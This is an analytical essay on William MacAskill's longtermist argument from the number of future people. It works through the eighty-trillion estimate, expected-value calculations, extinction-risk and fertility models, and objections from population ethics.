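# MacAskill's argument from the number of future people

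## The argument and how it reaches eighty trillion people

William MacAskill is a Scottish philosopher who taught at Oxford and is now a senior research fellow at the research group Forethought. He co-founded several organisations in the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reason to find ways to benefit others as much as possible. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities of our time. Much of the book's case depends on how many people could live in the future. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species and its population stays at its present size, eighty trillion people will live in the future, ten thousand for each person alive now.

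The definition of longtermism has since become standard, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) uses it. Longtermism is a weaker claim than the one MacAskill had defended a year before the book. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career. They define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. They argue that in these important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does most of its good there. A reader can accept longtermism and reject strong longtermism, since improving the far future can be one key priority among several without outweighing the rest.

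### The premises and the conclusion

MacAskill's premises are that future people count morally, that there could be a great many of them, and that people alive today can make their lives better. He concludes that improving the long-term future should be one of today's main moral priorities.

MacAskill relies on ordinary judgments to support the claim that future people count. In one example, a hiker drops a glass bottle, and a child will later cut herself on the shards. He thinks the hiker has the same reason to clear up the glass whether the child comes along in a week or in a century. He treats distance in time like distance in space, which can make people seem unreal but doesn't make them matter less.

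MacAskill gives two reasons for sometimes giving present people more weight than future ones. People have special relationships with family, friends and fellow citizens, and they owe something to contemporaries whose work benefits them. His argument is compatible with both reasons because it requires only that the interests of future people matter significantly, as the interests of strangers still matter to someone who cares more about her own children.

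MacAskill then brings in numbers with another everyday judgment, that it is better to save ten people from a fire than one. But the people in the fire already exist, while many future people will exist only if present generations act in certain ways. Whether the judgment also applies to those future people is a separate moral question.

On the last premise, MacAskill grants that working out the long-run effects of an action is very hard, but he points to cases where effects do last. After we burn fuel today, atmospheric carbon dioxide will take hundreds of thousands of years to return to its preindustrial level, and the American founders wrote a constitution that has stayed mostly the same for almost 250 years. He thinks we can improve the future by making sure that civilisation survives, which adds to the number of future lives, or by changing its direction, which alters how good those lives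 are.

### Eight billion people for ten thousand centuries

The calculation takes one line. MacAskill puts the lifespan of a typical mammal species at around one million years, a figure that comes from the fossil record, and holds the population at about eight billion. If each century brings one full set of new people, then

8 billion people × 10,000 centuries = 80 trillion people.

This version makes two simplifications. It uses the whole million-year lifespan of a typical species, but *Homo sapiens* has already existed for about 300,000 years, leaving 700,000. It also assumes that people live for a century, but world life expectancy at birth is about 73 years. Shorter lives mean that more people pass through a population of the same size. Eight billion people at a time over 700,000 years gives 5.6 quadrillion person-years, and dividing by 73 gives about 77 trillion people. The two simplifications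 almost cancel, so the headline figure is only about four per cent too high.

MacAskill writes that even if the population fell to a tenth of today's, over 99 per cent of the humans who will ever live would not yet have been born. The *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future give the working, which counts years of life instead of people. A population of 775 million lasting a million years would live 775 trillion years, against about 3.7 trillion years lived so far, so the past comes to roughly half of one per cent of the future. (The note states the comparison backwards, but the figures are clear.) Counting people gives a slightly lower share. About 117 billion people have ever lived, and a population of 775 million with lifespans of 73 years would add some 7.4 trillion over 700,000 years. On that count, a little over 98 per cent of all people are still to come, and future people outnumber past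 and present ones by about sixty to one.

Future people would outnumber past people long before a million years had passed. At today's population and life expectancy, another 117 billion people, as many as have lived so far, would live within about 1,100 years.

MacAskill says that precise estimates of the future population are neither possible nor necessary. He offers eighty trillion as an illustration of scale, so the fair test is whether the number stays enormous when the assumptions change, not whether it is an accurate forecast. The figure is a simple product, so this is easy to check. Halving the duration or the population halves the result.

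### Why MacAskill thinks the mammal figure is low

MacAskill notes that other mammals can do little about the threats that end a species. Humans have sophisticated tools, can plan far ahead for situations they have never faced, and share a culture that lets them act in groups of millions. Some of these abilities also let them destroy themselves, and he accepts that civilisation could end within a few centuries. He argues that the two possibilities do not offset each other, because extinction can remove at most the whole future, about a million years on the mammal assumption, while survival can multiply that future hundreds or thousands of times.

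His examples use life expectancy, the probability-weighted average of how long humanity might last. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of lasting 500 million years, until the Earth is no longer habitable. Even if it dies out tomorrow in the other 90 per cent of cases, its life expectancy is 0.1 × 500 million, or 50 million years. A 1 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, until about when the last ordinary stars form, gives a life expectancy of 10 billion years. MacAskill chose 500 million years as a cautious figure; the End Notes cite estimates that complex life or humans could live on Earth for another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years.

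MacAskill uses the 10 per cent and the 1 per cent as illustrations and does not derive them. Much smaller chances would still matter. A one in 500 chance of lasting 500 million years adds a million years to the expected lifespan, as much as the mammal figure, and so does a one in a million chance of lasting a trillion years. A critic who wants to keep the expected lifespan near a million years therefore has to give the long futures lower odds than these, and the lifespans of other mammals do not settle whether that is right.

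The possibilities for population size are lopsided in the same way. The future population can be at most eight billion smaller than today's, but there is no equally definite limit on how much larger it could be. MacAskill observes that today's population is over a thousand times that of the hunter-gatherer era. If all land outside Antarctica were as densely populated as the Netherlands, about 70 billion people would be alive at once, nine times the present number. Settlement beyond Earth would remove even that limit.

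A diagram in the book uses one human figure for every ten billion people. Ten figures represent the roughly hundred billion people who have lived so far, and one represents the present generation, which MacAskill rounds up from eight billion. For the future, he assumes that the population stays at its present size and that humanity lasts 500 million years on Earth. At one figure per century, the full diagram would need five million figures. MacAskill cuts it short and tells the reader that the rest would fill twenty thousand pages, or 250 figures to a page. The mammal-based future would take 10,000 figures, or about forty pages at the same density. Readers are likely to remember the diagram, but it is based on a duration 500 times longer than the one used to calculate the eighty trillion.

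### The expected number of future people

To combine durations, population sizes and uncertainty in one quantity, longtermists use the expected number of future people. This is the number of people in each possible future, weighted by the probability of that future and added up:

expected number = p₁N₁ + p₂N₂ + p₃N₃ + …

Here each N is the number of people in one possible future and each p is the probability of that future. The expected number of future people can be very different from the most likely number. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 60 per cent to extinction in the near future, with no future people, 39 per cent to a future of 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) people, and 1 per cent to a future of 10¹⁸. The most likely number is zero, but the expected number is about 10¹⁶, nearly all of it from the 1 per cent.

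Greaves and MacAskill make the point with similar figures. Being 50 per cent sure that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if the starting estimate is ten billion people per century for a million years, a 1 per cent credence (degree of belief) in a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by a hundred.

They take their estimates of how many lives the future could hold from Newberry (2021), *How many lives does the future hold?*, a technical report from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They use three settings from the report, each with and without digital minds, which are conscious beings that would run on computers, if such beings are possible.

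| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, mammal lifespan | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The top row is MacAskill's calculation with a population of 11 billion (the United Nations projection for 2100) and the result rounded to the nearest power of ten. For the Solar System, Newberry multiplies the Earth's 11 billion people by two billion, because the Sun gives off about two billion times the power that reaches the Earth, and gets a population of roughly 2 × 10¹⁹. He treats every duration between one million years and the five billion years left in the Sun's present phase as equally likely, and uses the midpoint of 2.5 billion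 years. For digital minds, he assumes that they run on one per cent of the available sunlight and that each needs about as much power as a human brain, around 20 watts.

The numbers in the table are rough. The two Solar System rows have different durations, although Newberry derives only one, 25 million centuries, which he seems to have rounded up in one row and down in the other. The Milky Way row without digital minds contains a larger error. Newberry says he multiplies the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy, at least 10¹¹, but that product is about 10³⁰ lives per century, not 10²⁵. Greaves and MacAskill repeat the lower figure. The error makes the future look smaller than the method implies, so it does not help their case, but it is a reason to rely on the table only for general scale.

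Greaves and MacAskill draw three estimates of the expected number of future beings from these scenarios. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as a minimum for any reasonable view. A one-in-a-thousand credence in the Solar System scenario would be enough to produce it. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in that scenario and none in digital minds or settlement beyond the Solar System. For their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, they assume that humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and they give zero credence to any larger future.

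The figure that made the book's argument famous is therefore the lowest of the three, though a lower one is defensible. Greaves and MacAskill leave out a figure of 10¹³ from Newberry's table, which is based on how long *Homo sapiens* has survived so far rather than on mammals in general.

The three estimates differ mostly in how much credence is given to the largest futures. The scenarios differ by so many powers of ten that, as Greaves and MacAskill point out, the largest one with any credence tends to determine the average. A credence of 0.01 per cent in the Milky Way without digital minds contributes 10³² people, and it then hardly matters how the remaining 99.99 per cent is divided. The bottom row of the table would contribute more than the mammal-based figure unless its probability were below one in 10³¹.

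Greaves and MacAskill think that nobody is entitled to that much confidence, since there is no known scientific obstacle to space settlement or digital minds. They ask the reader to imagine learning that civilisation has spread across many solar systems, and to consider whether this would be as surprising as winning the lottery. This is a good reply to someone who rounds the probability down to zero, but it does less to show that the average is informative, because an average determined by its most speculative term mainly reflects a guess about that term. Greaves and MacAskill take this worry seriously, and they include the two smaller estimates so that their case need not depend on tiny credences in speculative futures.

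### Earlier versions of the argument

The calculation is nearly forty years older than the book. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) made it in a *Foreign Affairs* article on nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war. Some had argued that a war killing everyone would be only about ten times worse than one killing several hundred million people, and Sagan replied that this ignored everyone who would never be born. He assumed a static population, an average lifetime on the order of 100 years, and roughly ten million years for a successful species, which gave some 500 trillion future people. MacAskill uses the same method, but Sagan's species lifespan is ten times as long as his, and Sagan's population is about five billion. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contributed to the moral side of the argument. MacAskill adapted the broken bottle from it, and Wilkinson,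 in *How to neglect the long term*, lists it among the defences of impartiality between people at different times. Nick Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), considered the accessible universe instead of Earth, and argued that advanced technology could sustain a vast population of happy people there. He concluded that utilitarians should care more about the safety of technological development than about its speed, because delaying that future loses far less value than never reaching it. Beckstead (2013) turned these ideas into an explicit argument in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral dissertation that MacAskill read and commented on chapter by chapter. Beckstead argued that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great, and that some present actions can be expected to shape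 its course to a degree that is not ridiculously small. He concluded that what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for that course.

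## How long humanity may last and how many people may be born

The fossil record gives some support to the duration MacAskill uses for humanity, but it covers only natural causes of extinction. He simply assumes a constant population, but most demographers expect it to shrink.

### What the survival record supports

Mammal species typically last one to ten million years, and hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct close relatives, have averaged about 970,000 years. Newberry gives both figures and settles on one million years for humanity, the low end of the mammal range. Hominins are the closer comparison, but he doubts they are the better guide because our species helped wipe out many of the others.

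The survival of our own species is also evidence about the natural risk of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculate how likely that would be at different levels of risk. If the risk had been one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting so long would have been about one in a million. At one in 87,000 a year, it would have been one in ten. They conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. Using the two million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed, they get a probable bound of one in 870,000.

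A species that died out early would have left nobody to do this calculation, so humanity's long survival could be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways. In their simplest model, it can at most double the bounds. The bias becomes severe only if observers capable of science need a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which the researchers find implausible.

These bounds assume that the risk of extinction stays constant over time, which is roughly true of many kinds of organism. The expected time left is then one divided by the annual risk, however old the species is. A species with an expected lifespan of a million years still has a million years to go at the age of 300,000. An annual risk of one in 87,000 gives humanity 87,000 more years. At ten billion people per century, a round number used from here on, that is 8.7 trillion people, and the bound for the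 genus gives 87 trillion. The true natural risk is probably lower than these bounds, so the expected time left is probably longer.

All this leaves out nuclear war, engineered diseases and every other danger that earlier humans did not face. Even the natural bound may be too optimistic. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation has its own weaknesses, which could interact with threats our ancestors survived.

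Estimates that include man-made dangers are far higher. The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped derive the natural bound, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Newberry also lists median estimates for extinction by 2100 of 19 per cent, from participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, and 1 per cent, from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2021. These are judgments, not based on a track record of similar events. Ord's figure also covers catastrophes that fall short of extinction, but the calculations below treat all of it as extinction risk.

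### If the risk never falls

Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. It survives the present century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of centuries that humanity will complete:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

Now suppose that someone removes all of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. Humanity is then certain to complete this century, and the sum becomes

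1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r.

The difference between 1/r and (1 − r)/r is exactly one century, whatever the value of r.

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Expected future people | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 50 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 10 trillion | 10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 100 trillion | 10 billion |

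The higher the risk, the more likely the extinction that removing it prevents, but the shorter the future it saves. These two effects cancel, so the gain is the same whether the risk is high or low. Removing only half of this century's risk gains half a century.

Being unsure about r does not change this. Someone who gives equal credence to a permanent risk of one in six and a permanent risk of one in 10,000 should expect about 5,000 further centuries, or 50 trillion people. But removing this century's risk adds one century in either case, so the average gain is still only one century, or ten billion lives.

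In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses models of this kind to argue that longtermists overstate the value of reducing risk. One calculation he disputes is Bostrom's from 2013. Bostrom assumed a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in all, and inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad objects that this holds only for cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the billion years. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, some 90,000 times lower than Ord's figure. People alive today also have little control over the risk in distant centuries.

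Thorstad's other objection concerns background risk, the risk from dangers that an intervention does not address. He considers a proposed $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. On the most favourable published estimate, which ignores other risks, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad instead assumes a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century. The cost then rises to $50, because people saved from a pandemic soon face other dangers. If the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. This result depends heavily on the pessimistic 20 per cent figure. With a total risk of 1 per cent per century, the same programme is cheaper than the charities.

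If the risk of extinction is permanently high, any single success in reducing it can be expected to achieve little, although people who believe the risk is high usually take that as a reason to work on it. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point gains ten billion lives when the risk is 1 per cent in every century, but only 600 million when it is one in six.

### If the risk falls after this century

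The main reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in each later century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to complete 10,000 centuries, including this one. Its chance of surviving this century is five in six, so it can now expect to complete about 8,333. Removing this century's risk would raise that number to 10,000, a gain of about 1,667 centuries, or about 17 trillion lives at ten billion per century. If the risk were one in six in every century, removing this century's risk would gain only ten billion lives.

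Removing this century's risk of extinction gains fewer lives if the danger lasts longer. If the risk is one in six per century for ten centuries before it falls, removing this century's share gains about 3.2 trillion lives, compared with about half a trillion if the danger lasts twenty centuries. Most of the benefit is lost because humanity would probably still die out in one of the other dangerous centuries.

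Ord's estimates fit a time of perils much better than a constant risk. Newberry reports that Ord puts the total risk over the whole future at about one half. If the risk were one in six in every century, the chance of a catastrophe within 2,000 years would be 97 per cent. So although Thorstad's model is a good test of what follows from a permanently high risk, it does not describe what Ord believes.

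Defenders of the longtermist case add that it doesn't require confidence that the risk will fall. Suppose someone gives the time of perils in the example a credence of only 1 per cent, and otherwise expects a risk of one in six forever. Removing this century's risk then gains about 177 billion lives in expectation, nearly eighteen times the gain of about ten billion under constant risk. A credence of 0.06 per cent is enough to double the constant-risk gain. To keep the gain close to ten billion, a critic has to be almost certain that lasting safety will never come. The arithmetic is sound, but, as with the space settlement scenarios, the answer depends mostly on a guess about one unlikely case.

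Some evidence bears on that credence. Humanity has reduced its uncertainty about asteroid impacts. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that astronomers have identified the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and that the estimated chance of one that size hitting Earth in the coming century is one in 120,000. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500. Settling beyond Earth would also help humanity survive because, as Newberry notes, almost all natural catastrophes are confined to this planet.

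But weapons, unlike asteroids, become more dangerous as science advances. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that technologies nobody has yet developed may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, and that progress in biology is reducing the money and skill needed to cause a catastrophe. Losing control of advanced AI is one of the main extinction scenarios in their review, although some people expect such AI to make humanity permanently safe. An extinction risk of one in 10,000 per century is also a demanding target. The upper bound on natural extinction risk is only one in 870 per century based on our own species' record, and one in 8,700 based on that of the whole genus. To meet the target, man-made risk would have to fall almost to zero and stay there for a million years. The fossil record cannot help us judge how likely that is, because no earlier species has faced dangers of its own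 making on this scale.

### If fertility stays low

*With a Whimper*, a chapter by the economists Michael Geruso and Spears for *Essays on Longtermism*, responds directly to MacAskill's diagram and questions the other input. If fertility worldwide settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American level in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. MacAskill's diagram would then need three figures to represent them instead of five million, and four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

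Their projection follows each group of people born in the same year as they age, have children and die. It uses the United Nations' central projection until 2100, then moves every country to the same fertility rate over a few decades. They repeat this for rates between 1.0 and 1.8 children per woman.

| Children per woman | Where this rate is normal now | Figures still to come | Year births fall below 10 million |
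|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 3 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 3 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2 | 2270 |

A rough calculation shows why the exact fertility rate matters so little. Replacement fertility is about 2.05 children per woman in a population where few children die, so at 1.66 each generation is 81 per cent as large as the one before. At today's 140 million births a year, a generation of thirty years is 4.2 billion people. If every later generation shrinks by 19 per cent, the total is 4.2 billion ÷ 0.19, or about 22 billion. (The full projection is higher because fertility takes decades to fall that far.) Even at 2.0 children per woman, the total is only about 170 billion. There cannot be eighty trillion future people if average fertility stays even slightly below replacement permanently.

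Geruso and Spears project what would happen if currently normal behaviour continued, but they do not predict that the decline will continue down to the last couple. They say MacAskill is answering a different question, since his diagram shows what could happen. They worry that within a few centuries the population could become small enough for a disaster to cause human extinction. In that case, low fertility would shorten humanity's future as well as reduce the number of people alive at any one time.

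Their main evidence that fertility may stay low comes from countries with good records. In 27 of them, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen below 1.9 for some group born since 1950, and it has not since risen above two in any of them. They also cite a forecast by the statisticians Raftery and Ševčíková, who give a 90 per cent chance that world fertility will remain below replacement until 2300.

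In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) conclude that persistently low fertility is likely but not certain. They find that policies to encourage births can change annual fertility figures considerably while hardly changing how many children women have over their lives. In the 2025 draft, they note that in many populations even women who have children have too few to replace the population, so a fall in childlessness alone would not be enough.

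The United Nations' latest projection, in *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), is that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It gives an 80 per cent chance of a peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. The next revision was due in 2026 but will not appear until 2027, according to The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026). In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement level, which they put at about 2.2 children per woman because more children die in poor countries. The UN's central projection is that fertility will not fall below replacement for another two decades, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility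 rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

### Whether the decline would last

Fertility may recover. The forecast that Geruso and Spears cite gives a 10 per cent chance of this by 2300, and a later recovery could still come early in a million-year future. If fertility returned to the replacement rate, the population would stop shrinking and settle near the size it had reached. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) include such recoveries among the scenarios in *Long-term population projections*. If the population levelled off at one billion and humanity lasted a million years, ten trillion people would still be born. With a 10 per cent chance of that outcome and a 90 per cent chance of only 30 billion future people, the expected number would be about one trillion. That is an eightieth of MacAskill's figure, but more than thirty times the low-fertility projection.

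Groups whose members have many children could also come to make up most of the population, if enough of those children stay in the group and have large families themselves. If women in a group average four children and 60 per cent of those children stay, the group grows by about 17 per cent per generation, and a million people become eight billion in roughly 1,700 years. If only half stay, the group shrinks. Geruso and Spears reply that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, that children often leave their parents' way of life, and that any large effect would take around seven centuries. That delay matters for the next few centuries, which are their concern, but much less for a count over a million years, because a group that kept its high fertility would have plenty of time to grow.

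The length of the extrapolation also makes it uncertain. Geruso and Spears point out that the UN's 1990 projection for 2025 was wrong by only 3.6 per cent, but projections over a few decades do well largely because most of the next generation's parents are already alive. That advantage disappears over several centuries. In *Human Extinction*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) extrapolate from a five-year trend. The number of young children per adult of childbearing age fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and they find that if it keeps falling by that percentage every five years, humanity dies out by 2394. After a century, their assumption implies about half a child per woman. Geruso and Spears are more careful, since they use rates that are normal somewhere today, but a few decades of low fertility in 27 countries are weak evidence about the next thousand years. The same doubt applies to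 MacAskill's assumption of a constant population, which would require births and deaths to balance almost exactly for some 30,000 generations.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which Newberry leaves out of his main estimate, gives a reason to doubt that vast numbers of people will be born, without using any evidence about risk or fertility. Suppose two totals for all the people who will ever live, 200 billion and 80 trillion, seem equally likely at first. If a person alive today is like a random pick from everyone who ever lives, the chance of being the 117 billionth, about where people born now come, is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 80 trillion on the larger. This early place in history therefore favours the smaller total by 400 to one. The main reply uses the self-indication assumption, which treats a person's existence as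 evidence for a larger total. If 400 times as many people ever live, any particular person is 400 times as likely to be among them, and this exactly cancels the shift towards a short future. Critics object that the assumption also makes one's own existence overwhelming evidence that the universe contains an enormous or even infinite number of people, which seems too much to learn from merely existing.

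## From a large number to a moral priority

MacAskill's three premises do not yet show that future people are a priority. In his review of the book, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2023) applies the same argument to philosophers. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but it doesn't follow that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. Showing that a group is a priority also requires comparing how much good people can do for that group with how much they can do for others.

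Greaves and MacAskill make the comparison by calculating expected value. They take their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives to come, and suppose that someone lowers the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million:

10¹⁴ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives.

On this calculation, the tiny reduction in risk is worth as much as saving a million lives. The calculation assumes that the value of an action is its expected value, that the value of an outcome is the total well-being in it, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. It also assumes that future lives will be good on average, and that humanity will have its 10¹⁴ lives if it survives the near-term danger. The result changes greatly if some of these assumptions are wrong.

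| Assumption | Value of cutting extinction risk by one in 100 million |
|---|---|
| 100 trillion future lives, all counting equally | 1,000,000 lives |
| 80 trillion future lives | 800,000 lives |
| A one-in-six risk of extinction in every century | 600 lives |
| Permanently low fertility, with 30 billion future lives | 300 lives |
| 100 trillion future lives, discounted by 1 per cent a year | 100 lives |
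| Only the 8 billion people alive now count | 80 lives |

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one 21,000th of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of this kind would defeat their argument. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting, though economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent of economists who specialise in discounting agreed that the rate should be zero.

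### The value of extra lives

"Future people count" can mean that it matters how well life goes for people who will exist anyway, or that it matters whether more people come to exist. The broken bottle example supports only the first reading, because the child will walk along that path whatever the hiker does. The extinction calculation depends on the second, since nearly all of the million lives would otherwise never begin. Someone can agree that hurting a child a century from now is as bad as hurting one today and still think that nobody loses anything if a child is never born.

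Plant therefore thinks that MacAskill should have used the premise "hypothetical people count", which readers would find much less obvious. MacAskill defends this stronger claim, but only in a later chapter. In a passage that Crooked Timber (2023) quotes, he explains that how we should evaluate the end of civilisation depends greatly on population ethics, the study of how to value changes in who exists and how many people there are.

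MacAskill favours the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of well-being, so adding a happy life improves an outcome. The best-known objection is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a world of two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at a well-being of 1 each, is better than a world of ten billion people at 100 each, because its total well-being is two trillion rather than one trillion. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that this implication is not a decisive reason to reject a theory, though Plant notes that many philosophers still think it is.

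Because MacAskill is unsure which theory is right, in practice he uses a low critical level, the level of well-being a life must exceed to add value. Only the well-being above that level counts. If future lives have an average well-being of 10, a critical level of 1 reduces the value of adding them by a tenth, and a level of 9 reduces it by nine-tenths. If the level is above 10, adding them makes the world worse.

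The main alternative is neutrality about new lives, the view that creating an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. In *The Weight of Forever*, Wolfendale describes MacAskill's two arguments against this view and distrusts them. The first starts from the non-identity problem. Small changes in when people conceive lead to different children, so any large policy eventually changes who exists. If a government acts on climate change, the people alive two centuries later will not be the people who would otherwise have lived then. The policy makes none of them better off, since without it they would not have existed. MacAskill argues that someone who is neutral about new lives therefore cannot say that the policy improves the distant future.

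His second argument is about a woman with a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will suffer from migraines. If she takes supplements first, she will have a different child, who won't have migraines. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one must be as good as having the other, but waiting is clearly better.

Kieran Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, replies that having a child is on a par with having none, which is different from being equally good. A career in philosophy may be on a par with a career in poetry, but a well-paid job in philosophy is still better than a badly paid one. In the same way, having either child can be on a par with having none, even though having the child without migraines is better. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, agrees that this is consistent, and adds that a neutral view can rank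 populations of the same size by their well-being even when they contain different people. MacAskill's arguments therefore don't refute this version of neutrality.

This version has its own problems. Steele, who also has a chapter on neutrality in *Essays on Longtermism*, illustrates one that John Broome identified. Suppose two people have a well-being of 3 and 4. On this version, adding a third person at 1 makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Raising the third person to 3 and lowering the second to 3 then improves it, because total well-being is higher and everyone is equal. So the final world, with three people at 3, cannot be worse than the original one, even though one of the original people is worse off and only the newcomer has gained. Adding people can cancel out gains in the same way. Steele argues that someone who is neutral about new lives may be unable to say that world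 peace, followed by a vast number of excellent lives, is better than extinction.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, accepts that unrestricted neutrality fails for this reason. She limits it to cases where no alternative would make the extra people better off. This limit blocks the example at its first step, because the third person could have had 3 instead of 1.

Setiya uses neutrality to question the importance of extinction. He compares world peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Many people think the step from the first to the second is the greatest loss. With eight billion people alive, the second outcome kills about 7.9 billion of them. Extinction kills the remaining 80 million and, on MacAskill's figure, also prevents 80 trillion births. If those births count fully, the final step is about ten thousand times worse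 than the first, and if they don't count, it is about a hundredth as bad. Setiya concludes that if neutrality is right, longtermists' mathematics rests on a mistake.

Richard Chappell replies in *Puzzles for Everyone* that neutrality is harder to accept than Setiya suggests. It implies that a future utopia would be no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for people alive now could make up for an extinction that kept all later generations from existing. He asks readers tempted by that trade to imagine Cleopatra making it two thousand years ago.

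Greaves and MacAskill's reply doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people will live whatever happens, and that an action has a one in 100 million chance of making all their lives a tenth better. Its expected value still equals 100,000 lives, without counting any extra people. Setiya can accept this, since he agrees that we should care about improving the lives of those who will exist. The reply fails only on views on which populations made up of different people can't be compared. Greaves and MacAskill reject those views because such views would also leave little reason to protect distant generations from climate change.

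Their reply also covers the possibility that future lives will be bad on average, because improving a bad future is still worthwhile. But the reply then requires a lasting way to improve the future other than preventing extinction. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects longtermism on moral grounds alone has to accept severe theoretical drawbacks, and that questioning the factual claims is more promising, including claims about how much influence people alive today have.

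### Predictable effects on the far future

MacAskill assesses a long-term change by multiplying its significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is how much better the change makes the world at any one time, persistence is how long the change lasts, and contingency is the extent to which it would not have happened anyway. If a reform lasts for a million years but would otherwise have come 300 years later, it makes a difference for only 300 years, or 0.03 per cent of the time it lasts.

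MacAskill's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant doubts this, because many people seem to have reached similar ideas about women's rights, gay rights and animals at around the same time. He argues that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, this would not show that anyone can change the next million years. MacAskill thinks the present may be unusual because institutions and values are still easy to shape but may soon become hard to change. Plant replies that people often think their own time is special, and that MacAskill has argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at the pivotal time in history.

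The general worry is that an action's predictable effects fade over time, which is known as washing out. If later events have a 1 per cent chance each year of undoing an improvement, it lasts 100 years on average. Over a million-year future with a constant population, it then affects one ten-thousandth as many people as a permanent improvement would. The objection concerns only predictable effects. An ordinary shopping trip may change who is conceived and so greatly alter the distant future, but nobody can tell whether for better or worse, and Greaves and MacAskill think these possibilities cancel out in expected value.

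Greaves and MacAskill reply to the objection with the idea of a persistent state, a condition the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. An action can have lasting expected value if it changes the chance of ending up in a better persistent state instead of a worse one. Extinction is the clearest example, since there is almost no chance that humanity would evolve again. They regard humanity's survival as a persistent state too, but that claim is less secure because survival lasts only if later risks are low, an assumption that Thorstad's model of constant risk drops.

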